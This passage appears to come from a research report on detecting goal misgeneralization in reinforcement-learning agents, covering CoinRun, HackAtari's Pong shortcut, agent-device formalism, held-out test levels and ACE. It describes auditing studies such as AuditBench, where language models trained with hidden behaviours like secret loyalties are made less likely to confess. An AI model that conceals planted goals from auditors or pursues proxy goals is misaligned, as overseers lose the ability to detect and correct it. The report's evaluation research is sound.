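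WEDGE would miss the CoinRun proxy if its recordings came from ordinary levels. The coin's distance from the end wall never varies in those levels, so that feature would fail the check, and an agent that nearly always succeeds leaves few failures to explain. If the coin had been moved away from the wall in some levels, the same procedure might well find the problem, because success would fall sharply in those levels. WEDGE could therefore help identify a proxy after someone else had broken the correlation.

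Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to the purpose of a goal test in *EnvHarness* with EnvRigger, a system built for agents that are themselves language models. EnvRigger examines successful and failed attempts at a task, identifies flaws in the agent's behaviour and writes code that wraps around the existing environment. For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the code can hide the mug in a drawer before the episode starts. The original program still checks for success, so the intended goal stays the same.

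Huang and colleagues mention that the wrapper can block a "fragile shortcut" if the diagnosis finds one. But if an agent succeeds every time, EnvRigger treats the environment as too easy and makes it harder. In CoinRun, that could mean more saws and wider chasms with the coin still at the end. EnvRigger also rejects environments that seem unsolvable, so, like a learnability score, it might discard a level with a moved coin. The researchers measured task performance, which rose by up to 9 points on held-out tasks, but did not test for wrong goals.

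In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the language model being trained redesigns the generator of its own environments to improve later training. Using this arrangement to test goals would be risky, because a model that overlooked a misleading correlation as an agent may also overlook it as a designer.

### Features that nobody mentions

People write task descriptions to explain the task, so they leave out details they consider unimportant. A misleading correlation often involves one of those details. The maze prompt described walls, open squares, the start and the cheese, but the agent saw a coloured picture. If the mouse had learned to look for a green wall, GPT-4 could not have discovered this by reasoning about the numbers in the prompt. It could still have suggested changing the colours as general advice, but its printed list doesn't include colour.

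An experiment on chat models shows how much a tester's starting scenarios can matter. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have hidden behaviours and had an investigator model look for them. In one setting, the investigator could read conversations that an automated tester had produced from 106 ready-made scenarios, many of which involve opportunities for serious sabotage. With these conversations, it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 when it could only chat with the models. But it identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 by chatting. The researchers attributed the tester's limited usefulness to its narrow scenarios, which were not designed to cover every possible behaviour.

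A program could widen the search by reversing one of WEDGE's checks. WEDGE discards features that don't vary, but these are the most likely sources of a misleading correlation. A language model could write many small functions that measure things in a level, and a program could run them on thousands of training levels and report the functions whose values never change. Logging the coin's position wouldn't work, because the position changes with the length of the level. The model would have to write a function that measures the coin's distance from the end wall. The game's code would help, because it names many things that a short description leaves out.

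### How many variations are enough

The earlier arithmetic about rare exceptions also applies to variations written by a language model, with one important addition. If each variation independently separates the proxy from the intended goal with probability q, all n variations miss with probability (1 − q)^n. With q = 0.05 and n = 100, this is 0.6%, so the test looks almost certain to succeed. But the generator may have a blind spot and never vary the relevant feature at all. If the probability of this is b, the chance of missing the proxy becomes

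b + (1 − b)(1 − q)^n.

| Variations (q = 0.05) | No blind spot | b = 0.05 | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 39% | 49% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 5.6% | 20.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 5.0% | 20.0% |

With b = 0.2, going from 100 variations to 1,000 improves the test by half a percentage point. Lowering b, for instance by including the source code in the prompt or adding a second generator, improves it far more. If two generators had independent blind spots, each with probability 0.2, both would miss the feature only 4% of the time. Language models learn from much the same text, so their blind spots probably overlap, and pairing a model with a random program or a person might work better than pairing it with another model. A filter that throws out changes because they look trivial could raise b again.

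Estimating b requires many different correlations, and Nait El Barj and Sautory studied only one. GPT-4 failed to name the location in 20% of queries, but that doesn't mean b was 0.2, because a model that names a feature in four queries out of five has no blind spot for it. If the queries were independent, the model would miss the feature in all of three queries less than 1% of the time.

### A test with planted proxies

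A fair test would use agents whose proxy goals are known to the experimenters but hidden from the language model. The experimenters would write new games, build a different misleading correlation into each, and train agents on them with a correct reward. They would then use levels they designed themselves to confirm that each agent pursues the proxy. None of the games or correlations should have been published before.

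The generator would receive the code and the task description. In a separate condition, it would also receive recordings of the agent. The people who write its prompts and implement its suggestions should not know the proxies either, because in the maze study the researchers' knowledge entered through that work. Every method would get the same number of levels. The test would compare the model's changes with random changes to the game's parameters and with changes written by people who have no more information than the model. It should also include a fixed checklist, since one containing "move the goal" would have done as well in the maze as GPT-4's printed answer.

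The experimenters could score a level by comparing the rewards of two scripted players like those described earlier, one that pursues the planted proxy and one that pursues the intended goal. They could then run the trained agent in the same level to see whether the difference appears in practice.

The test also needs control agents without a planted proxy, because a generator that reports a proxy in every agent will find all the planted ones, and only the controls can show that its reports are unreliable. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a language model acting as an auditor read 50 answers from a chat model and had to describe its hidden quirk or conclude that it had none. When the answers were replies to direct questions from an ordinary Llama model without a planted quirk, the auditor concluded that there was none only 8% of the time. It usually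 invented a goal of maximizing user engagement. With two other prompts, it gave the right answer about half the time.

The number of agents limits how precisely such a test can estimate b. Even if a generator finds the proxies of all 50 agents, b could still be as high as about 6% at 95% confidence. This bound applies only to proxies like the planted ones.

No one appears to have published such a test for language models that design variations for reinforcement-learning agents. *AuditBench* is the nearest equivalent. Its 56 models each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and further training makes them less likely to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, doesn't know which behaviour it is looking for and may make ten guesses at the end. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target, and in 58.0% with the best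 additional tool, which has a second model write varied texts for the target to continue. Sheshadri and colleagues found most of this gain in models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it rather than from example conversations.

These results concern habits that the researchers deliberately trained into chat models, whereas a misgeneralized goal arises by accident from a correct reward. The investigator also varied text rather than levels. Still, the design applies well to reinforcement-learning agents. Agents like the 108 that Brown and Young trained would be suitable targets because exhaustive testing has already established what each one prefers.

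Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, provide a rough human baseline. They trained agents in Ms. Pac-Man with four different rewards: for eating dots, for eating energy pills and ghosts, for surviving and for losing a life quickly. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from one of four kinds of explanation. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. People who saw a video of the agent in a similar situation were right 53.0% of the time. With the other kinds of explanation, such as a picture highlighting what had influenced the agent's next move, people were right between 22.5% and 34.9% of the time. Participants were often overconfident.

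They chose from four options that included the right answer, an advantage that a tester looking for an unknown proxy lacks. Even with video, they mistook the dot-eating agent for one that hunts energy pills and ghosts slightly more often than they identified it correctly. Towers and colleagues attribute such errors to goals whose strategies overlap. The researchers took their clips from ordinary play and did not build situations in which the dots lay in one direction and the energy pills in another.

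## Telling a wrong goal from a lost ability

Suppose a language model writes a CoinRun level with the coin moved, and the agent scores 0. The agent may be pursuing the wrong goal, but it may also have died on an unfamiliar course, or the coin may be out of reach. A tester can narrow down the cause by making the task easier, recording what the agent does, or comparing formal explanations of its behaviour.

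### Making the game easier

If an agent does worse after a change that makes a game easier, added difficulty can't be the reason. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) provides 50 variations of 16 Atari games, including many simplifications. The games' source code isn't openly available, so HackAtari alters each game while it runs by overwriting values in memory. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic, overwriting the values that control the cars' colours or movement can turn every car black or stop the traffic.

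The researchers worked out what the memory cells did and chose and wrote these variations themselves. They credit a language model only with a reward function for the submarine game Seaquest, which ChatGPT 3.5 wrote from a description of the game and its objects. This function rewards the agent for rescuing divers, so it changes the intended goal and isn't a variation in the sense used here. HackAtari therefore shows what simplifications can reveal about an agent, but gives no evidence that a language model would think of them.

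By 2025 the collection had grown to more than 224 variations of over 33 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used it to test six kinds of agent that play from screen images. Four (DQN, C51, i-DQN and M-DQN) estimate how much reward each move will bring, while PPO and IMPALA learn a policy directly. All six had trained only on the original games. The study measured scores, so its evidence about goals is indirect.

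To check that the variations were easier, the researchers also had people play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each participant practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for another 15 minutes and its variation for 15 more. The final data included 128 of the 160 people who completed the study.

For both people and agents, the researchers calculated the change in score as

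change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|,

where M is the player's score in the original game and R is the score of random play. M′ and R′ are the same scores in the variation. A value of −100% means that the player has fallen to the level of random play.

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in the other two, slightly in Bank Heist and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA lost more than half of its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the other agents generally lost more.

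The human results are an imperfect measure of difficulty. Everyone played the variation last, after the most practice, and each game had only eight or nine players on average. The sample instruction page for Freeway also includes the hint that all cars are stopped, although players were later asked what they thought had changed. No agent received such a hint.

Some variations also give more points. When Obelix replaced Asterix in the game Asterix, people's average score rose from about 1,360 to 20,400, but the score of random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063. Subtracting the random score doesn't fully correct for this. The increase in people's scores in Kangaroo, from 460 to 2,431, is more convincing because that variation only removes the monkeys and falling coconuts.

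### The frozen opponent in Pong

The best-understood drop in performance is in Pong, where the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can track that paddle instead of the ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found this shortcut in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* by building agents whose decisions a person can read. Their system lists the objects on the screen, calculates relations such as the distance between two objects, and chooses a move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

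The researchers then found a correlation of more than 0.99 between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the paddle more reliable to follow.

One variation tested whether ordinary neural-network agents used the same shortcut by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agents dropped to about the level of random play. A second variation, now part of HackAtari, keeps the opponent visible but freezes it after it returns the ball, until the agent hits the ball back. This leaves the ball's flight unchanged and, if anything, makes the opponent weaker.

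Pong is scored as the player's points minus the opponent's, and random play scores about −20.6. In the tests by Blüml and colleagues, freezing the opponent reduced PPO's score from 18 to −15, a change of −85% by the formula above. IMPALA's score fell only from 9 to 6, or −10%. People's scores rose from −15.2 to −12.2, a 55% improvement by the same formula, but the confidence intervals were −18 to −10 and −17 to −6, so this could easily be noise. People also played much worse than IMPALA in both versions. The human data suggest that the frozen version is no harder, but they are weak evidence of how well people understand Pong.

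Retraining provides stronger evidence. In the original HackAtari experiments, the score of a PPO agent trained on ordinary Pong fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when the opponent froze, but one trained in the frozen version reached 18.1. This kind of agent can therefore learn to win the frozen version. Removing the opponent from the list of objects also let the readable agents play well whether the opponent was visible or not.

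Importance maps, a common tool for inspecting agents, would not have revealed any of this. They highlight the parts of the picture that influence a decision, and here they marked the ball and both paddles. The agent therefore seemed to be attending to everything it should, but the maps didn't show what it used each object for.

Delfosse and colleagues treat the Pong case as goal misalignment, with "keep level with the opponent" as the side-goal. But the agent could equally be trying to return the ball and using the opponent's paddle to estimate where the ball is. In that case, it has the right goal but relies on a brittle cue. Under either interpretation, the agent would line up with the frozen paddle and miss the ball, so the frozen level can't show which is correct.

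Under this report's behavioural definition, a failure is goal misgeneralization if the agent still does something competently. An agent whose paddle reliably stays level with the frozen one meets this definition, while one whose paddle merely jitters has lost an ability. The final score could be −15 in both cases, but a record of the two paddles' heights would distinguish them.

As in the earlier cases, people suspected the proxy before they built the test. But freezing an object is simple, and a generator that froze each moving object in turn would have revealed the shortcut in Pong without anyone suspecting it first.

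### What the other drops show

Most of the other drops in score are weaker evidence that an agent learned the wrong goal. The table gives average scores from the study by Blüml and colleagues, and the last column is an interpretation that the scores alone don't establish.

| Game and change | PPO, original → changed | People, original → changed | Likely explanation of PPO's drop |
|---|---|---|---|
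| Pong, opponent freezes | 18 → −15 | −15.2 → −12.2 | Reliance on the opponent's paddle, as a goal or as a cue |
| Boxing, player coloured red | 99 → −1 | −2.8 → −0.9 | The agent no longer recognizes its own boxer |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 7.6 | 17.7 → 35.8 | The agent gets stuck among stationary cars |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 13,525 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | The agent never learned the remaining task |
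| Bank Heist, two banks become police cars | 1,062 → 0 | 269 → 242 | Unclear, because the game may be harder |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 997 → 674 | Unclear, because people also did worse |

In Boxing, the colour change affects neither the rules nor the opponent. Two PPO agents that received processed pictures marking the objects still scored 80 and 96 with the red boxer. The ordinary agent therefore seems to use colour to tell which boxer it controls. If it can't find its boxer on the screen, it has lost an ability, and nothing suggests that it now pursues another goal.

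Crossing stationary traffic in Freeway looks trivial, but the agents probably failed at it because they had never learned to walk around a car that doesn't move, not because they had a wrong goal. PPO did worse in the variation from the table than in another variation with stopped cars, labelled "stop all cars edge", where it scored 39. IMPALA had the opposite pattern, scoring 35 in the table's variation and 11 in the other. Each agent could still cross the road when the cars stood in one arrangement, so neither had stopped trying to reach the other side.

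In Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who is supposed to climb to her joey at the top of the screen. Agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys, and they score nothing when the monkeys are removed. The game's reward favours punching, even though the agents appear to be pursuing the wrong goal. In the HackAtari experiments, fighting monkeys earned 4.5 times as many points as the rescue described in the game's manual. Delfosse and colleagues therefore class Kangaroo as a case of badly defined reward, which the definition of goal misgeneralization excludes.

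Even without that problem, the score of 0 would be weak evidence about the agent's goal, because an agent that has never learned to climb will fail to rescue the joey whatever its goal is. A PPO agent trained from the start in the version without dangers also scored 0, as did random play. People could solve the level, but this kind of agent apparently couldn't learn to do so by trial and error. Agents did learn to reach the joey when the researchers let them start on a randomly chosen floor, which was sometimes closer to it.

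The same applies to Donkey Kong without barrels. Delfosse and colleagues stopped each game at 50,000 points, and everyone in their small human test reached that limit. PPO scored 0 whether it had trained on the original game or on the variation.

Simplifying a game can rule out added difficulty as the reason an agent fails, but the agent may still fail because the simpler game looks unfamiliar. Blüml and colleagues conclude from the drops in score that agents consistently learn misaligned policies. Their results support the narrower claim that the agents depend on features people can do without. Scores alone can't show which of these dependencies amount to wrong goals.

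### Recording what the agent does

Langosco and colleagues recorded both where their CoinRun agent went and what it scored. They counted an attempt as a capability failure if the agent died or got stuck, and as goal misgeneralization if it missed the coin but reached the end. But they counted capability failures in levels where the coin was usually at the end, and misgeneralization in levels where it was placed at random. It is better to count every outcome in the same levels, in case the change to the environment itself causes capability failures.

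In their experiment with a permeable end wall, the agent always ran on through the wall, although its critic gave the highest values to positions beside it. Movement was therefore better evidence than the agent's internal estimates. PPO trains the critic and the policy, or actor, on top of shared image-processing layers. If V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from situation s onwards, training in its simplest form compares the estimates before and after a move:

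δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount factor. If δ is positive, the move turned out better than the critic predicted, and training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. A negative δ makes the move less likely.

The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 pictures from different stages of CoinRun levels and found that a visible coin made no difference. They also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, although they say the coin might still have had some.

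As an invented example of how the actor and the critic could disagree, suppose the critic's estimate is 9 at the wall and 6 beyond it, and γ is 0.999. Stepping through the wall then gives δ = 0 + 0.999 × 6 − 9, or about −3, so training on this step would have discouraged the actor from taking it. But the wall was solid in training, so the step never occurred and nothing forced the actor and the critic to agree about it. In the test, the actor chose its moves without using the critic's estimates.

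Langosco and colleagues point out that such a disagreement could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

Movement is easy to record when the program already stores the position of every object. The memory cells used to create the HackAtari variations, for instance, also contain the positions of objects, so a tester could log whether the chicken in Freeway waits behind a stationary car or walks back down.

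### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal way to decide whether behaviour is directed at a goal, based on earlier work by Laurent Orseau, who ran this experiment for them. The method compares two explanations of an agent's path. Either an "agent" chooses moves to reach some goal, or a "device" follows a fixed rule from observations to actions.

Let τ be the recorded path, R a possible goal written as a reward function, and d a possible device. The two explanations give the path the probabilities

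p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · w(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · w(d).

The weights w(R) and w(d) are the prior probabilities of each goal and each device, and each set adds up to 1. The sum weighted by w(R) is called the agent mixture, and the sum weighted by w(d) is called the device mixture. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. The same calculation ranks the possible goals, since the probability of each goal given the path is proportional to p(τ | R) · w(R).

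An agent's path can be evidence that it is pursuing a goal rather than moving at random. Suppose a grid has 400 squares, each equally plausible as the goal, and an agent makes ten moves in a row that are each the only best move towards one particular square. If the agent moves at random with probability ε and otherwise makes the best of four moves, it makes the best move with probability 1 − 3ε/4. Averaging the tenth power of this over all values of ε from 0 to 1 gives about 0.12. Dividing by 400, because any square could have been the goal, leaves about 0.0003. An agent that always moves at random would produce the same path with probability (1/4)¹⁰, or about 0.000001. The goal therefore explains the path about 300 times better than random movement does, even after the division by 400.

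The actual experiment used a 20-by-20 grid with walls. Every accessible square was a possible goal. The devices could observe only what lay directly in front of them: an empty square, a wall, the start or the goal. The researchers wrote scripts that produced four kinds of path from random starting squares:

- **In distribution:** the goal is in its usual place, and the path leads there.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** the goal has moved, but the path leads to the old place.
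- **Capability failure:** the moves are random for 50 steps, unless they happen to cross a memorized route, which the path then follows to the goal.
- **Robust:** the goal has moved, and the path leads to the new place.

The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
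| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

If both explanations start out equally plausible, the last column is 1 / (1 + e^(A − D)), where A and D are the numbers in the agent and device columns. For capability failure, the rounded figures give about 0.05, close to the 0.0674 in the table.

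The method correctly separates the aimless path from the other three. It classifies the misgeneralizing and robust paths the same way because each leads efficiently to a single square, and the reward then distinguishes between them. The paths were scripted, so the experiment tests the definition and provides no evidence about trained agents.

The researchers acknowledge that the method is hard to apply in larger environments. Someone has to list the possible goals and weight them sensibly, which brings back the problem of proxies that nobody has named. The method also needs to know how an agent with each goal would behave. In a grid, this takes a shortest-path calculation. In a video game, one option is to train an agent for every candidate goal, which the researchers call intractable. Each of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so a list of 1,000 goals would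 take about 30,000 hours.

The division into agents and devices can also be ambiguous. In Pong, a paddle that follows the other paddle can be described as a simple device ("move up if the other paddle is higher") or as an agent with a simple goal ("be level with the other paddle"). The weights and what the devices are allowed to observe determine which description explains a recording better. Someone still has to choose these assumptions, although the formalism makes them explicit.

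### What a generator should supply with each variation

A language model that writes a variation can make the result much easier to interpret by also supplying proof that the level can be solved, such as a recorded solution or one of the scripted players described earlier. The Kangaroo result suggests that it should also supply evidence that the tested agent has the necessary skills, since people could solve that level but PPO couldn't.

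The generator should also write a control level, which changes the difficulty in the same way as the test level but keeps the misleading correlation, to isolate the effect of the change in difficulty. HackAtari's simplifications often change several things at once. For example, removing the monkeys from Kangaroo takes away a danger, a source of points and a familiar sight, so a lower score could have several causes.

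Finally, each attempt needs a log of which candidate goal the agent reached, and preferably of its whole path, so that a tester can check later for goals that weren't on the original list. The code that writes the log should be separate from the reward code, so that a mistake in one doesn't affect the other.

Suppose a generator moves CoinRun's coin to the top of three small platforms above the normal route. Getting it takes three precise jumps that the agent never had to make before. In the control level, the coin stays at the right-hand end, but the same three platforms form the only way across a chasm. An agent that simply runs to the right must make the jumps to cross, and then it gets the coin. A scripted player gets the coin in both levels, so both can be solved.

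The following scores are invented. Two agents make 100 attempts at each level.

| Outcome | Agent A, control | Agent A, moved coin | Agent B, control | Agent B, moved coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the coin | 92 | 4 | 30 | 22 |
| Reached the end without the coin | 0 | 90 | 0 | 8 |
| Died | 6 | 5 | 65 | 64 |
| Ran out of time elsewhere | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The coin is worth a reward of 10, but agents A and B average only 0.4 and 2.2 in the level with the moved coin. The control shows that A can make the jumps, and A usually runs to the end of the level. If A were pursuing the coin, it should reach it in roughly 92 of 100 attempts. It reaches the coin in only 4, and this gap of 88 percentage points is strong evidence that A mostly doesn't pursue the coin.

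B's gap is only 8 points. The standard error of the difference between its two success rates is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 0.06,

or about 6 points, so the gap could easily be chance. B fails mainly because it can't manage the jumps, and the test says little about its goal. If neither agent nor the script had taken the moved coin, the tester would have to suspect the level itself.

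This comparison assumes that the two levels are equally difficult, and a language model might misjudge that. The tester could check with a reference agent that trained with coins in many places. Its success rate should be about the same in both levels. The tester should also repeat the comparison with many pairs of levels, because 100 attempts at one pair may only reveal a peculiarity of that pair.

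The remaining alternative explanation of A's behaviour, which also complicates Pong, is that A pursues coins but recognizes them only when they lie next to a wall. The generator could test this with another level, in which a piece of the end wall stands beside the moved coin without blocking the route. If A still runs past, it probably isn't looking for coins near walls either. If it now jumps up and takes the coin, the tester should also try the piece of wall on its own, because A might be heading for the wall.

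## Training on variations and keeping others held out

If an agent runs past the coin in a test, designers can add levels with moved coins to its training. This fixed the problem in the known cases, sometimes with very little variety in the levels. But the agent's score on further levels with moved coins is then weak evidence about any other proxy it may have learned. Designers therefore need to keep some variations out of training, and it matters how much these differ from the ones the agent practised on.

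### How much variety repaired the known failures

Langosco and colleagues trained several CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran to the end of the level. Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made this much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further, though they published the rates only as a curve. If the 2% applies to their usual 100,000 levels, about 2,000 levels with moved coins were enough to produce the drop, even though running to the end worked just as well in the other 98,000.

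In their replication, Shah and colleagues moved the coin less far but apparently in many more levels. They drew its position from a range ending at the right-hand end of the level, with possible positions spaced 10% of the level's length apart. Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% learned to reach coins anywhere. That range contains only three positions, so about two thirds of the training levels would have had the coin short of the end. The results are averages over ten training runs, each tested on 1,000 episodes.

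The problem was harder to fix in the cheese maze. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the training region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the exact corner no longer always led to the cheese.

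The difference may come from where the agent starts. The CoinRun character always starts at the far left, so an agent that runs right until it sees a coin and then takes it will succeed wherever the coin is. Coins in the last fifth of the level are enough to teach this rule. In the maze, an agent can head for the top right corner and then look for the cheese nearby, which works well when the cheese is always in a small region around that corner but fails when it is at the bottom left. Training also does little to discourage the detour, since ten wasted moves reduce the reward by only about 1% at the discount Langosco and colleagues used. If this explanation is right, the repaired CoinRun agent might still fail in a level where it starts to the right of the coin.

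The developers of the agent that followed a misleading partner suggested training it with a wider range of partners, but Shah and colleagues did not test this. They did fix the problem in Monster Gridworld by using the longer training episodes described earlier.

In each of these tests of goal generalization, the researchers varied the feature they already knew to be at fault. The 2% figure therefore applies to designers who know that the coin's position is the problem. Designers who didn't know could have used the same 2,000 levels to try new wall colours without fixing the problem. The figure also doesn't apply to other games, since ordinary training needed about 10% in two of the three grid worlds used to study regret.

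Langosco and colleagues point out that they trained agents on the kind of level used in the test only in the mixing experiment. That experiment shows that agents can learn to pursue the coin when some of their training requires it, but not that varied training makes an agent pursue the intended goal when something else changes.

### Three degrees of being held out

The weakest way to hold levels out is to use new random seeds. Shah and colleagues reserved roughly the first 100 million CoinRun levels for training and tested on later ones. This detects an agent that has memorized its training levels, but it can't detect one that has learned a proxy if the proxy works in every level the generator produces, as it does in the original CoinRun.

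A more demanding test holds out a whole kind of change from training. For example, an agent could train with moved coins and then face coins of another colour or a level with extra objects. The experiment with coins in the rightmost 20% partly meets this standard, because the test changed the same feature as the training but by a larger amount.

An agent can earn the full reward in training and still fail a test of this kind. If the coin is yellow in every training level, going to the yellow object earns the full reward no matter where the coin is. An agent that pursues the coin anyway does so because of how its network happens to generalize. Researchers could measure how often this happens by rotating which kind of change they hold out. With six kinds, they would train six agents, leave a different kind out of each agent's training, and test each agent on the kind left out. None of the repairs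 described above included such a test.

The changes can also come from a person or program that had no part in writing the training variations. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* shows how much this can matter, although it tested competence rather than goals. The researchers wrote level generators for four games, trained agents on the generated levels and tested them on five human-designed levels per game.

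The largest gap between generated and human-designed levels was in Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal at the top. Agents trained on levels of gradually increasing difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the human-designed ones. One human-designed level has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces, but the researchers were unsure why the agents also failed in the other four. The gap was much smaller in Solarfox, where the player collects gems. The agent trained on hard generated levels got about 63% of the maximum score on new levels of that kind and between 45% and 76% on the human-designed ones, though these figures come from a single training run.

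Levels from a new source may still contain the same misleading correlation. The researchers suspect that agents learned to navigate in Frogs relatively easily because the goal is always at the top of the screen. An agent that only moves up would then look the same as one that seeks the goal, in both human-designed and generated levels. The two sources were also not fully independent, because the researchers studied the human-designed levels before writing their generators.

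They also compared the sources directly by plotting 1,000 generated levels per game and the human-designed ones as points on a plane and looking for clusters. In Boulderdash, a game of digging for gems, all five human-designed levels lay far from the generated ones. A tester can use such a plot to see that two sets of levels differ, but it is a poor guide to whether they break a particular correlation. Moving a coin changes only a couple of squares in a level but can separate two goals, while new walls can change hundreds of squares without separating any.

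### When one generator writes both sets

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 variations of the cheese maze, moving the cheese, rearranging the walls and changing the mouse's starting square. But the original game always had a green panel behind the cheese, and the model's code draws the panel wherever it puts the cheese. The designers train a new agent on 800 variations and hold back the other 200 for testing. The success rates below are invented.

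| Test mazes | Agent trained on the original game | Agent trained on the 800 variations |
|---|---|---|
| Original mazes, with the cheese in the corner | 99% | 99% |
| The 200 variations held back | 20% | 97% |
| Cheese and green panel in different places | 20% | 20% |

The agent trained on the original game goes to the corner, and the other goes to the green panel. In the last row, both take the cheese only when it lies on their way. The rise from 20% to 97% reflects a successful repair of the corner-seeking. But the designers would have no reason to suspect the panel, because seeking the panel and seeking the cheese earn the same score on all 200 held-back variations.

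The held-out test can only detect proxies that training has already discouraged, because the same language model designs both sets of variations. If the model never separates the cheese from the panel, training won't discourage the agent from using the panel as a proxy for the cheese, and the test won't detect it. Adding more variations to either set doesn't help if they also keep the two together.

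If the test levels come from a second source, the result depends on how many features both sources fail to vary. Suppose the second source also fails to vary 60% of the features that the first never varied. Its test could then catch at most 40% of the proxies that depend on those features, still far better than a shared generator, which would catch none. Rewording the prompt or switching to a newer version of the same model may reduce the overlap only a little.

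### The ACE agent

Designers can also let an agent learn from test levels without giving it any reward there. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, did this with ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, which they presented as a solution to the CoinRun failure. The agent learned in several steps:

1. It trained in ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end, and recorded which situations brought a reward.
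2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the images from its first 50 time steps. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared these images with the recorded ones and produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to reaching the end and taking the coin.
4. A person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and picked the correct one.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps in levels with moved coins, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward.

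A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximized the average of the two hypotheses. The researchers tested all agents on 50,000 levels with moved coins, none of which the ACE agents had seen before.

| Agent | Levels in which it took the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent, trained only in ordinary levels | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
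| ACE agent with the human choice | 71.70% |

The ACE agent outperforms random movement to the right by 16.20 percentage points and the standard agent does so by 3.63, which Armstrong and colleagues call a more than fourfold improvement. The difference between the two agents is 12.57 points. With 50,000 levels, the sampling error is about 0.2 points, although this doesn't account for differences between training runs.

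The ACE agent's behaviour supports the claim that its goal changed. In one level, both agents jump over the coin, but the ACE agent goes back for it while the standard agent keeps jumping against the wall at the end. Extra practice alone seems unlikely to explain the gain, since 100,000 steps are only 0.05% of the standard agent's 200 million. An agent that practised for the same 100,000 steps with the wrong hypothesis would have been a useful control. The researchers also do not break down the 28% of levels in which the ACE agent missed the coin, so it is unclear how often it died and how often it went past the coin.

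The 71.70% therefore measures how well an agent can adapt without rewards to a new environment that already separates the coin from the end of the level, when a person chooses between the two explanations. This is useful because designers often can't provide a reward after deployment. But the test levels were held out only by seed. The standard agent had never encountered a moved coin, so its 59.13% instead measures performance on a variation it hadn't seen. Fortune (2023) reported that Armstrong had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that his company, Aligned AI, was aiming for an agent that needed none.

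### Why the unrewarded levels must break the correlation

ACE was proprietary in 2023, but *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for image and text classifiers. This version trains two or more classifiers to fit the same labelled examples, but encourages them to disagree about some new, unlabelled ones. In CoinRun, each classifier would predict whether an image shows a rewarded situation. One might learn to recognize the coin and another the end wall.

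Let p₁(x) and p₂(x) be the probabilities that the two classifiers assign to "rewarded" for a new image x. The chance that the first answers yes and the second no is

p₁(x) · (1 − p₂(x)).

ACE finds the images where this product is highest and trains the classifiers to reduce

−ln p₁(x) − ln(1 − p₂(x)).

If p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.4, this quantity is about 0.87. It falls to about 0.10 if p₁ rises to 0.95 and p₂ falls to 0.05. ACE does the same with the roles reversed, so a slight initial disagreement about an image grows into a clear one.

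ACE requires the user to specify the smallest share of new examples on which the true explanations differ. With 1,000 new images and an assumed share of 10%, ACE by default picks the 50 images most likely to get "yes, no" and the 50 most likely to get "no, yes". Daniels and colleagues found that ACE performs poorly when the true share is below the assumed one. If the new levels always keep the coin at the end, reaching the coin and reaching the end never differ, so the true share is zero and any positive assumed share is too high. The explanations ACE learns would then have to differ in some other way.

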